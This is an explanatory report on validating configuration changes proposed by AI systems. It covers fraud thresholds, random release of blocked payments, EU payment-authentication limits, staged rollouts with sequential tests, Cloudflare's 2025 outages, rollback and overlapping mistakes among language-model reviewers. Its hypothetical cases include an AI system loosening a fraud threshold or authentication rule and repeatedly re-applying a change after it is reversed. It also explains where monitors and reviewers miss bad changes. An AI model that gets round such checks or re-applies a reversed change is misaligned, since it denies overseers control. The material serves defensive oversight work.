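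Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that old outcomes and current scores cannot by themselves guarantee today's fraud rate. The proof compares two situations with identical records, one in which none of today's automatically accepted payments are fraudulent and one in which all of them are. Any method that relies only on these records must make the same decision in both, so it cannot be right in both. A validator needs at least one further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly fraud can change.

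### Replay, a rival model and early indicators

The validator can begin by replaying last week's payments through the old and new thresholds, which takes only minutes if the scores are on file. The replay shows how many payments would be treated differently, how large they are and which customers made them. The validator then repeats the replay with payments at least 120 days old, for which most fraud reports have arrived. Both replays must use only what the bank knew at the time of each payment, because a customer record that staff updated after a fraud would make the model look better than it was.

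In the example, the replay would find the 3,000 payments and predict the £7,500 loss from the model's own probabilities. It can't test those probabilities on payments that the bank blocked, so the next step is to compare them with a rival model's. A separate team builds the rival, which scores every payment without affecting any decision. If the main model estimates a 3% fraud rate for the affected payments and the rival estimates 6%, their estimates lead to different conclusions about whether the change saves money, and the validator should hold the change. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a rival trained on the same accepted payments also lacks data on the blocked ones.

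*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that running a candidate model in parallel is standard practice at large payment processors. Ant International went further and randomly divided about 28 million payments between its new model and two older ones from June to October 2026. In its business for small merchants, all three models scored payments without blocking them for the first eight weeks, because a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback (a disputed payment that goes back to the customer). The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.8% of those that turned out to be risky, compared with 16.5% and 7.4% for the older models.

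Each model then made real decisions for ten weeks. The new model's chargeback rate by value was 28% lower than that of the weaker older model (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%). Han and colleagues had followed these payments for only 11 to 83 days, so some reports were still missing for every model. The figures come from the company, and the test compared models rather than thresholds that an AI system had changed. A bank could compare an old and a new threshold in the same way, but if it looked at the results every day, it would need a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks.

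While it waits for fraud reports, the validator also needs useful early indicators, such as complaints, quick retries with a different card, and the share of blocked customers who confirm that the payment was theirs. Solozobov tested automated indicators on about 590,000 online payments, with artificial changes and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without outcomes. The combined indicators detected every change that altered the input data, but missed those in which fraud changed while the inputs looked the same. Skilled criminals try to keep the inputs looking the same.

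The most common indicator in finance is the population stability index. If *e*ᵢ is the earlier share of payments in score group *i* and *a*ᵢ is the current share, then

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ).

Banks typically treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. Suppose the share of payments scoring between 0.04 and 0.08 doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. If those payments form one group and all others form a second, the index is only about 0.002, a hundredth of the 0.2 level. The validator should therefore count the payments near the threshold directly.

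Other tools use a model's own probabilities to estimate how many frauds it is missing. Solozobov warns that this is circular, because when fraud changes, the probabilities become less accurate and the estimates typically become too optimistic just when the bank needs them.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

The most direct way to learn the fraud rate among blocked payments is to let a few of them through. For each payment that the threshold would block, a program that the AI system does not control draws a random number and releases the payment with a known probability *q*. It records *q* and waits for the outcome. Each fraud among the released payments then counts as 1/*q* frauds:

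estimated frauds = Σ *y*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if released payment *i* was fraudulent and 0 if it was not.

With *q* at 2%, the bank would release about 60 of the 3,000 affected payments a day, or 1,800 in 30 days. If 108 of these were fraudulent, the bank would estimate 108 × 50 = 5,400 frauds among all affected payments in 30 days, or 180 a day. The estimated fraud rate would be 6%, with a 95% range of roughly 4.9% to 7.1%. The whole range is above the break-even rate of 4%, which would give the validator measured evidence for refusing the change to 0.08.

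The bank can give riskier payments a lower probability of release, because releasing them costs more. But if it releases only 0.1% of them, each fraud it finds counts as 1,000, and a single case can distort the estimate. For investigations, the bank can give riskier cases a higher probability of selection, because checking a suspicious case costs no more than checking an ordinary one. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends selecting claims at random, with a probability proportional to their estimated risk.

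The payments to release must be chosen at random, with recorded probabilities, because weighting cannot correct for a selection that depended on unrecorded facts. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows this in a simulation of heart patients, only some of whom get the test that reveals the outcome. Weighting by the recorded information did not change how well the model ranked untested patients. The ranking improved substantially only when the weights included the unrecorded factor that affected who was tested. A fraud analyst who releases payments that "look fine" would create the same problem.

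Collecting outcomes for 30 days and waiting another 120 days for the reports takes five months. A bank should therefore release a small share of payments continuously, so it already has outcomes when the AI system proposes a change.

Those outcomes will be somewhat out of date, and Deng's method makes an allowance for their age. It automates a decision only if

upper estimate of the error rate + (largest change per day × average age of the evidence) ≤ limit.

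In one example using a public set of online payments, 6,643 random checks found 85 frauds among payments with scores up to 0.0373. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, but the evidence was 15.2 days old on average. Over that time, the remaining margin of 0.094 percentage points would cover a rise in the fraud rate of only about 0.006 points a day.

Deng tested the method on two datasets of card or online payments and one of cryptocurrency transactions. Under the assumption that fraud did not change, the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. For the online payments, allowing for a change of 0.05 percentage points a day cut the automated share from 84.4% to 5.4%. Neither payment dataset provided enough evidence to block anything automatically under a rule that at most 5% of blocked payments could be legitimate.

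More checking did not always mean more work. On the online payments, with outcomes three days late, the share of payments that needed a person varied with the rate of random checks:

| Payments checked at random | Payments that needed a person |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The method could not justify automation with too few checks, and too many checks filled the analysts' time. Deng simulated both the checks and the delays, so a real bank might get different figures.

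### The cost and ethics of releasing payments

Each released payment in the example costs the bank £2.50 on average (0.06 × £120 − 0.94 × £5). Releasing sixty a day costs £150, or £4,500 over 30 days, which is less than the bank would lose in one day at the wrong threshold. Releasing payments with higher scores costs far more, with an average of £57.50 each at a *p* of 0.5.

These averages don't show who is harmed. The bank knowingly lets through about 3.6 frauds a day that it would otherwise have stopped, and the victims never agreed to take part. Even if they get their money back, they still have to deal with the fraud. The releases also let about 56 honest customers a day make a payment that the bank would have refused. Without releases, the bank would keep refusing honest customers and not know how many.

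*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fraud system that learns from rewards, with an objective that a language model helps design. The paper acknowledges both harms, and its ethics statement calls for human review, a way for customers to seek redress, and monitoring for effects that differ between groups of buyers.

A bank that releases payments to test a fraud threshold should refund victims immediately and in full, without making them prove anything. It should also cap the size of the payments it releases, and exclude instant transfers and any payment it has a legal duty to stop. But each exclusion limits what the bank can learn. If it never releases a payment above £200, for example, the bank learns nothing from the test about larger ones.

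A gentler method is to draw the same random sample but have an analyst contact the customer before any money moves. Deng's random checks work this way. They are less reliable for scams, since a deceived customer may insist that the payment is genuine. The bank should still use this method for irreversible transfers, because a mistaken release could cost a customer their savings.

### Limits that need no fraud reports

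Good evidence about a threshold takes months to collect, so the validator also needs limits that it can enforce immediately. The values below are illustrative:

| Limit | Example | Effect on the change from 0.04 to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | 0.03 to 0.06 | Refused |
| Maximum step | 0.005 at a time, and 0.01 from the last fully reviewed value | Refused |
| Daily loss cap | £10,000 of additional expected fraud | Old threshold returns after about 11 hours |
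| Customer groups | No group's blocked share may more than double | Depends on the groups |

The range and the step limit would stop this change before it took effect. The loss cap applies to changes that pass both checks. Each time the new threshold accepts a payment that the old one would have blocked, the validator adds *p* times the possible loss to a running total. At £21,600 a day, the total grows by £900 an hour and reaches £10,000 after about 11 hours.

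This calculation again relies on the model's probabilities. If the actual fraud rate were 9% instead of 6%, the bank would have lost £15,000 by the time the cap took effect. A second cap, on the full amount at risk, avoids this problem because it does not use *p*. The 3,000 payments put up to £360,000 a day at risk, so a cap of £100,000 would restore the old threshold after six hours and forty minutes.

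A permitted range applies to only one model, because a new model can change what a score means, as with the risk scores for sign-ins. The validator should therefore treat a new model as a threshold change and also limit how far the daily number of blocked payments can fall. If the bank normally blocks 8,000 payments a day, the validator should hold any change that reduces the number to 5,000, whichever part of the system was changed.

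The check on customer groups matters most when a change tightens the threshold. Suppose the AI system lowers the threshold from 0.04 to 0.03 and blocks another 4,000 payments a day. New customers make only 20,000 of the bank's 1,000,000 daily payments, but 1,600 of the newly blocked ones are theirs. The change therefore blocks another 8% of new customers' payments and about 0.24% of everyone else's, a difference that can't be seen in the overall increase of 0.4%.

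One group may suffer more fraud than another, so a large gap in block rates between groups does not prove that the threshold is unfair. It is fairer to compare the share of each group's good payments that the bank blocks. To measure that, the bank needs to release or check a random sample of blocked payments from every group and record which were good. Until it has those results, the validator can hold any change that affects one group much more than the others and ask a person to decide.

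### The European payment-authentication standard

EU law already ties a related threshold to measured fraud. Providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three things: something the payer knows, something they have, and a physical characteristic. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a provider skip this for a remote payment that its risk analysis rates as low-risk. The payment must be within an amount limit, and the provider's fraud rate must not exceed the matching reference rate:

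| Payment amount up to | Fraud limit for card payments | Fraud limit for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by value over a rolling 90 days, and must count frauds even if it recovered the money. It must also analyse each payment in real time for warning signs such as malware, an unusual location or abnormal spending. If its fraud rate exceeds a limit, the provider must report this to the authorities immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment until the rate has been back within the limit for a quarter.

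Providers that use the exemption need an audit of their method, model and reported fraud rates at least once a year. The auditor must have expertise in IT security and payments and be operationally independent, but may work for the provider. An external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. Bank supervisors' guidance on independent model validation also covers who may review a model.

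These rules would be slow to catch a bad threshold. Suppose an AI system loosens a setting and a provider's fraud rate on card payments jumps overnight from 0.04% to 0.10%. At a constant payment volume, the 90-day average would take 30 days to pass the 0.06% limit, and late fraud reports would delay the warning further. A validator can apply the same limits much sooner by calculating a daily rate and correcting it for reports that have not yet arrived.

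The regulation still applies, but the law behind it is about to change. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee has also backed the text, and the full Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most provisions would apply from late 2028 or early 2029.

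The new regulation will govern strong customer authentication, and most of its technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force, according to PwC (2026). It also strengthens the duty to monitor payments, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers, and a provider's failure to monitor can affect who pays for a refund, as Mondaq explains. A bank that releases blocked payments at random would have to ensure that this did not count as a failure to monitor. The current fraud limits could change when the European Banking Authority drafts the new standards, so a validator should store the limits as dated values that staff can update.

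## Releasing a change in stages and undoing it

The checks described so far rely on a model of the system, such as a list of firewall rules, a formula for sign-ins or a set of fraud probabilities. A staged release applies the change to a small part of the live system and widens it only if measurements stay acceptable, so it can expose faults that the model leaves out. A firewall may not handle a rule as its documentation describes, or a correct sign-in rule may fail because an old phone app can't display the new prompt. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe Netflix's experience and doubt that any test environment can fully copy the live one. According to Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), which introduces a podcast on the company's configuration releases, the need for such safeguards grows as AI makes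 developers faster.

### From report-only mode to full release

Suppose a company wants its 50,000 employees to use a security key at every sign-in, and an AI system has written the rule. The company first runs the rule in report-only mode, which shows how many people it would affect but not whether they have their keys with them.

The rule then takes effect for a first group of 1,000 employees, often called a canary. A program outside the AI system's control should pick them at random. Even a random group can miss rare problems. If the rule locks out 50 particular employees, the group has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and one or two failures among 1,000 people would not stand out. The company should also add the critical accounts that service owners have named and watch each of them separately.

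If the first group has no trouble, the company extends the rule to 10% of employees, then half, then everyone, and measures the results at each stage. At the end, the validator confirms that every system has the approved version and stores that version as the last accepted state.

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for releasing a change in stages: a way to apply the change to part of a service, a way to evaluate the result, and a link between that evaluation and the release process. Without the link, the rollout can continue even after the evaluation shows a problem.

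### Comparing the first group with an untouched one

Failure rates also change for reasons unrelated to the release. If a phone network fails during the release, employees who can't receive their codes will fail to sign in under the old rule too. The company should choose a second random group, leave it on the old rule and measure both groups over the same period. ACM Queue's *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes a Google service that works this way. It tests only whether the changed group is meaningfully worse than the unchanged one, not whether either group is healthy.

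The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike. Microsoft's five-phase rollout starts with small, low-risk groups, which limits the harm but makes their results harder to compare with everyone else's.

Whether a staged release catches a fault also depends on what the team measures. At Netflix, the average wait before a film starts can stay the same while a few viewers wait far longer, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of waiting times. In another case, a drop in successful starts alerted the team to a software bug that stopped films from playing on several kinds of device. A validator for sign-in rules should also count successes, because if the sign-in page doesn't load, nobody gets far enough to record a failure.

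### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it is run once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. A validator designed to stop bad changes quickly repeats the test as data arrive. Each repetition gives random variation another chance to trigger a false alarm, and because the validator stops at the first alarm, later data can't correct the error.

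*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured the effect of repeated testing in simulated surveys where no real difference existed. Applying an ordinary 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced at least one false alarm in about 35% of runs. A test designed for repeated looks produced false alarms in fewer than 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the ordinary test's false-alarm rate can reach 100% with unlimited data.

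Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix repeat ordinary tests in this way. They warn that the false alarms lead people to look for faults that don't exist. Too many false alarms also give operators a reason to ignore the release system.

### A test with two boundaries

The sequential probability ratio test, introduced in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), avoids this problem. It keeps a running score that compares two explanations of the data, and has one boundary for each conclusion.

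Suppose 2% of sign-ins normally fail and the company considers 4% harmful. It accepts a 1% chance of reversing a good change (α = 0.01) and a 5% chance of accepting a harmful one (β = 0.05). After each sign-in, the validator adds the logarithm of the result's probability under the harmful rate divided by its probability under the normal rate:

- a failure adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693;
- a success adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.

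The validator reverses the change if the score reaches the upper boundary and accepts it if the score reaches the lower one:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55

lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99.

The validator waits for another sign-in while the evidence is between the thresholds for reversing and accepting the change. Seven failed sign-ins in a row would be enough to reverse the change, and 145 successful ones in a row would be enough to accept it.

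Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the formula for the test's average length. If the true failure rate is 4%, each sign-in raises the score by an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079. The score ends at the upper boundary in 95% of cases and at the lower one in 5%, so its average final value is 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99 = 4.18. Dividing 4.18 by 0.0079 gives an average length of roughly 530 sign-ins. About 21 of them fail, 11 more than normal.

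The sequential test needs about 460 sign-ins to pass a harmless change. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 1,050, whether the change was harmless or harmful. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, at the two failure rates the sequential test is designed to distinguish, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. The sequential test is slower at rates in between. If the true failure rate were 3%, it would take about 950 sign-ins on average and reverse the change about half the time.

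The delay in minutes depends on how busy the first group is:

| Sign-ins in the first group | Failure rate doubles to 4% | Every sign-in fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a minute (customers of a large bank) | 5.3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 2 a minute (the 1,000 employees) | 4 hours 25 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

These are averages, and some tests will take more than twice as long. A larger first group would shorten the wait without adding many failed sign-ins before detection, since the test needs the same number of observations. But it would expose more people to the new rule while the operator restores the old one.

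Netflix detected problems similarly fast, though with a different method and in ordinary software releases. Lindon and colleagues report that their test took about 65 seconds to detect the longer waits and 11 seconds to detect the failed starts. The company's earlier approach would have taken at least 30 minutes. Tests on rarely used devices take longer because their data arrive slowly.

The calculation assumes that sign-ins are independent. One locked-out employee who tries seven times would push the score to 4.85 and stop the whole release, so the validator should count only each person's first attempt.

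It also assumes that the normal rate stays at 2%. The validator can drop that assumption if it compares the changed group with an untouched group of equal size and looks only at which group each failure comes from. If the change is harmless, half the failures should come from each group. If it doubles the failure rate, two-thirds should come from the changed group. Each failure in the changed group adds ln((2/3)/(1/2)) = 0.288 to the score, and each failure in the untouched group subtracts 0.405. Detection takes about 74 failures on average, or 1,230 sign-ins in each group, so the company would need groups of more than 1,000. But a phone outage that affects both groups equally would no longer look like a fault in the new rule.

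Using several tests raises the false-alarm rate again. If the company tests five measurements at each of five stages and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, up to 25% of good changes could trigger at least one alarm. Dividing the 1% among the 25 tests keeps the total at 1%, but raises the upper boundary to 7.77 and the average detection time to about 910 sign-ins.

### Why staging misses changes that admit too much

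Failed sign-ins and help desk calls soon reveal a change that blocks too much, but nobody complains about one that admits too much, because it makes signing in easier. If removing the phone step cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the test accepts the change after about 220 sign-ins, less than half the number it takes to accept a harmless change.

The first sign of trouble may be an attack, and attacks on a small group are rare. If attackers try one of the newly exempt accounts once every 90 days on average, a one-day trial on a tenth of those accounts has about a 0.1% chance of including an attempt. For a looser fraud threshold, the first sign is customers' fraud reports, which can take weeks or months to arrive.

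A small first group doesn't necessarily limit the harm either. If a bad rule exposes a customer database through one of a company's 50 firewalls, an intruder who finds the opening can copy the whole database. An error on one router can also affect traffic well beyond it. In January 2026, an automated configuration error caused a Cloudflare router in Miami to leak route announcements, which other networks use to direct traffic.

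Staging therefore can't replace the direct checks on changes that loosen a rule, such as the search for newly permitted traffic or for sign-ins that need weaker proof. After those checks, the company can still keep the old rule running in report-only mode during the release and log every request that only the new rule admits. If the change was meant to admit 40 contractors and the log shows a 41st person, the validator should reverse the change without waiting for a statistical test.

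### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare was already releasing its software in stages when two configuration changes took down much of its network in late 2025. Neither post-mortem attributes the change to an AI system, although an AI model was involved in the first outage.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change Cloudflare made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC that day. A program queried this database every five minutes to build a file for a machine-learning model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The new permissions made the query return duplicate entries, and the file grew past a limit of 200 features, the traits that the model uses. The file went to the entire network, where it crashed the software that handles customers' traffic. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28.

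The permissions change was rolled out gradually, but the file built from it was not released in stages. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern and an unrelated failure of the company's status page led engineers to suspect an attack. They restored an earlier file at 14:30, and all services were normal by 17:06.

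The outage also stopped most people from signing in through Cloudflare Access, which controls entry to companies' applications, until staff bypassed the failing software at about 13:05. An older version of that software gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots would have turned away many real visitors, even though their own rules had not changed.

The second outage, on 5 December, began when engineers switched off an internal testing tool through a system that bypassed gradual release. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the off-switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50, so a monitor with that delay, however accurate, could not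 have confined the fault to a small group. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal took another minute to spread.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, explains why staged release didn't prevent either fault. New software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with free users, and the system could reverse it automatically. But configuration changes reached 90% of servers within seconds, because the company wanted to respond quickly to attackers. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 also began with a data update that skipped the gradual release used for software.

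Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the company had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them gradually, monitors the results and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a service can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If it has no usable old file, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what the company has chosen for that service. If the file contains authentication or firewall rules, letting traffic through unchecked would itself loosen the controls.

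Cloudflare believes that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. But Snapstone covers only the configuration that teams have added to it, and the company says that gradual release applies "in most cases". To help prevent faults, AI code reviewers now flag departures from the company's engineering rules so that people can review them.

### Ways to undo a change

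The most basic way to undo a change is to store the last accepted state and restore it if the change fails. The stored copy should include everything the setting depends on, such as group membership lists. But restoring Monday's firewall rules on Wednesday also removes any good rule added on Tuesday, so it is often better to reverse only the faulty change and run the invariant checks on the result.

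Whatever made a bad change has to stop before the change is undone. In November, Cloudflare's engineers halted the program that was producing the bad files before they restored the old file. Otherwise, a new bad file could have replaced it within minutes. If an AI system made the change, the gate should suspend its requests to change that setting before the operator restores the old state.

Operators need a way to undo a change that doesn't depend on the setting that changed. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed, and in November many customers couldn't log in to change their settings. Cloudflare says it has since built backup access routes for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

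A second method is to make each change expire unless somebody confirms it, a feature many network routers offer. The timer should run on the device, because a bad rule could block the validator's commands. The confirmation should arrive over a new connection, since an existing one may keep working even if the changed rule blocks new ones. The AI system that made the change must not be able to confirm it.

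The expiry time has to be long enough for the test to collect the results it needs. Fifteen minutes is usually enough for the bank with 100 sign-ins a minute, but the company with two a minute would collect only 30 results in that time and would reverse almost every good change. It could set the expiry to a full working day if the direct checks have already ruled out excessive access.

Automatic reversal is faster than manual reversal. In December, Cloudflare reversed its change 21 minutes after the alerts. If a program had restored the old setting as soon as the alerts arrived, the outage might have lasted about four minutes instead of 25. But the program would have to identify the right change, and a false alarm could make it remove a good one. If the change closed a security hole, reversing it would reopen the hole. For such changes, the organisation should prepare a safer fallback, such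 as blocking the affected service until a person decides what to do.

### What cannot be undone

Restoring a rule does not return stolen data or recover a completed instant payment. An intruder who got in through a loosened sign-in rule may have created another account or copied a password, and either would still work under the restored rule. After restoring the stricter rule, the operator should use the logs to list every allowed request that it would have blocked. Staff can then end the sessions those requests opened, replace exposed passwords and keys, and hold any payments that have not yet settled.

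Reversing a change can also cause problems. Prince reports that when Cloudflare restored its file in November, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard, disrupting access again between 14:40 and 15:30. An organisation that has locked out its whole staff should therefore let them back in gradually.

### Systems that keep reversing each other

An AI system may lower a fraud threshold because fraud is rising, and a rollback program may then restore it because too many honest customers complain. The AI system still detects the fraud, so it lowers the threshold again. If each acts within five minutes of the other, the setting can change 288 times a day. Measurements then mix the effects of both thresholds, and staff may struggle to find the cause, as Cloudflare's engineers did when good and bad files alternated.

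A program that corrects configuration drift (differences between live and approved settings) can cause the same loop. If an emergency tool blocks an attacker's address but doesn't record the block as approved, the drift program removes the block, and the attacker regains access until the emergency tool acts again.

The gate can prevent this by requiring every automated system, including those that reverse changes, to submit changes through it. After one reversal, it should refuse the same change, or a slightly altered version, until a person has reviewed the reason for the reversal. It also needs a rule for which setting applies in the meantime. This will usually be the last accepted setting, but during an attack it may be the tighter one, even if some honest customers have to wait.

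## Choosing and testing reviewers that fail in different ways

A staged release rarely reveals a change that is too permissive, and a direct check can pass a bad change if the check's specification is wrong. A second reviewer can help cover these gaps, but only if it catches bad changes that the first one misses.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers examine every change and the gate blocks it if either objects. A bad change gets through only if both miss it. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation of their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if the two reviewers always miss the same changes. Then

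P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the rate for unrelated misses, and the second adds the overlap. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes, the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation of misses | Bad changes that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
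| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better addition. If the second reviewer misses 30% of bad changes but its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, both reviewers miss only 3%, compared with 6.4% if the second reviewer misses only 10% but has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. Adding either reviewer also blocks more good changes. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of them, the pair blocks between 5% and 10%.

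Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have never had any contact, because some bad changes are harder to spot than others. Suppose 80% of bad changes are easy and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 42%. Each reviewer then misses 10% of bad changes overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss the same bad change 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6% of the time, a correlation of about 0.28.

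### Programs written independently

The best-known test of this problem used ordinary software, not AI. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

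Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. The common faults turned up at both universities, so they did not come from a shared teacher or course. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also cautioned that one small program might not be typical, and that their result did not make multiple versions useless.

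In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

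Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times, so voting helped most against the occasional very bad program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among programs that twelve language models had written for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would bring. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain.

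Varying the prompt style made almost no difference. Five programs written with the same style of prompt achieved 42% of the possible gain, and a mixture of styles achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value. These results come from writing programs rather than reviewing changes, but they give little reason to expect that telling a model to act as a strict auditor will make it an independent reviewer.

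### Language models that share mistakes

A second model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so two of the best models may share more errors than two mediocre ones.

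Majority voting is less reliable when reviewers make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of them, but it was often outvoted because the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If a single objection were enough to block a change, a correct objection could not be outvoted, but every mistaken objection would also block a change.

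These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't serve as *ρ* in the formula, which requires the rate at which both are wrong.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by one model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%.

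The gain may have come as much from the other company's model being capable as from it being a different model, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by that model alone. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original one. Song reports that many records of the same-model reviews lack the original output, and he excluded one run whose origin he could not confirm. The result supports using a different model if it is also strong, but even the better pair missed 43.3% of the errors.

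### Models that judge their own work

If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may also favour its own output. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores several models gave their own answers with those from other judges. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models were harsh on themselves and others very generous. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so it measures the bias against trusted reference judgements.

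For program code, much of a model's preference for its own work seems to be about style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), judges chose between two solutions to the same problem. When only one solution had a written description of what the code did, Claude chose it 84% of the time when its own code was in the comparison and 76% of the time when both solutions came from other models. Once the code had a uniform format, Claude's preference for its own work disappeared. A validator can likewise remove comments and put every change into a standard form before a model reviews it.

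Language models can catch some of their own security flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models would flag flaws in code they had written, using only cases where a solver had proved a flaw. The models flagged 70 of 89 cases (78.7%), though a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The 19 missed cases matter most for a validator, because a second pass by the same model would have let them through. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, concedes that a model family may fail to flag the kinds of flaw it tends to produce.

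### What each kind of reviewer misses

Reviewers that work by different methods are more likely to fail on different changes than two language models are. The checks described so far, together with language models and people, have the following strengths and gaps:

| Reviewer | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tool, such as a firewall or policy comparison | Any request the rules treat wrongly, even one nobody has ever made | A wrong specification, or anything its model leaves out |
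| Statistical test on live results | Unexpected effects on many users | Rare cases, excessive access and harm that appears late |
| Language model | A mismatch between the request and the change | Mistakes it shares with the model that wrote the change |
| Person | A change that makes no sense for the business | One wrong line in a long list, or the fiftieth request of the day |

A less obvious weakness of formal tools is that a rule can hold for the wrong reason. In *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), language models write a formal description of a security protocol and a prover checks it. If an error in the description prevents the protocol from ever running, the prover can still confirm that no secret leaks. *MASTA* therefore gives less credit to proofs with suspiciously few steps. Similarly, the rule "no outside address can reach the database group" holds for every firewall if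 the database group is empty. The validator should confirm that each rule applies to at least one real system.

A tool can also miss faults of the kind it was built to find. CodeQL, a widely used program that searches code for security flaws, found none of the 90 proven flaws in *Broken by Default*, although the models themselves identified most of them.

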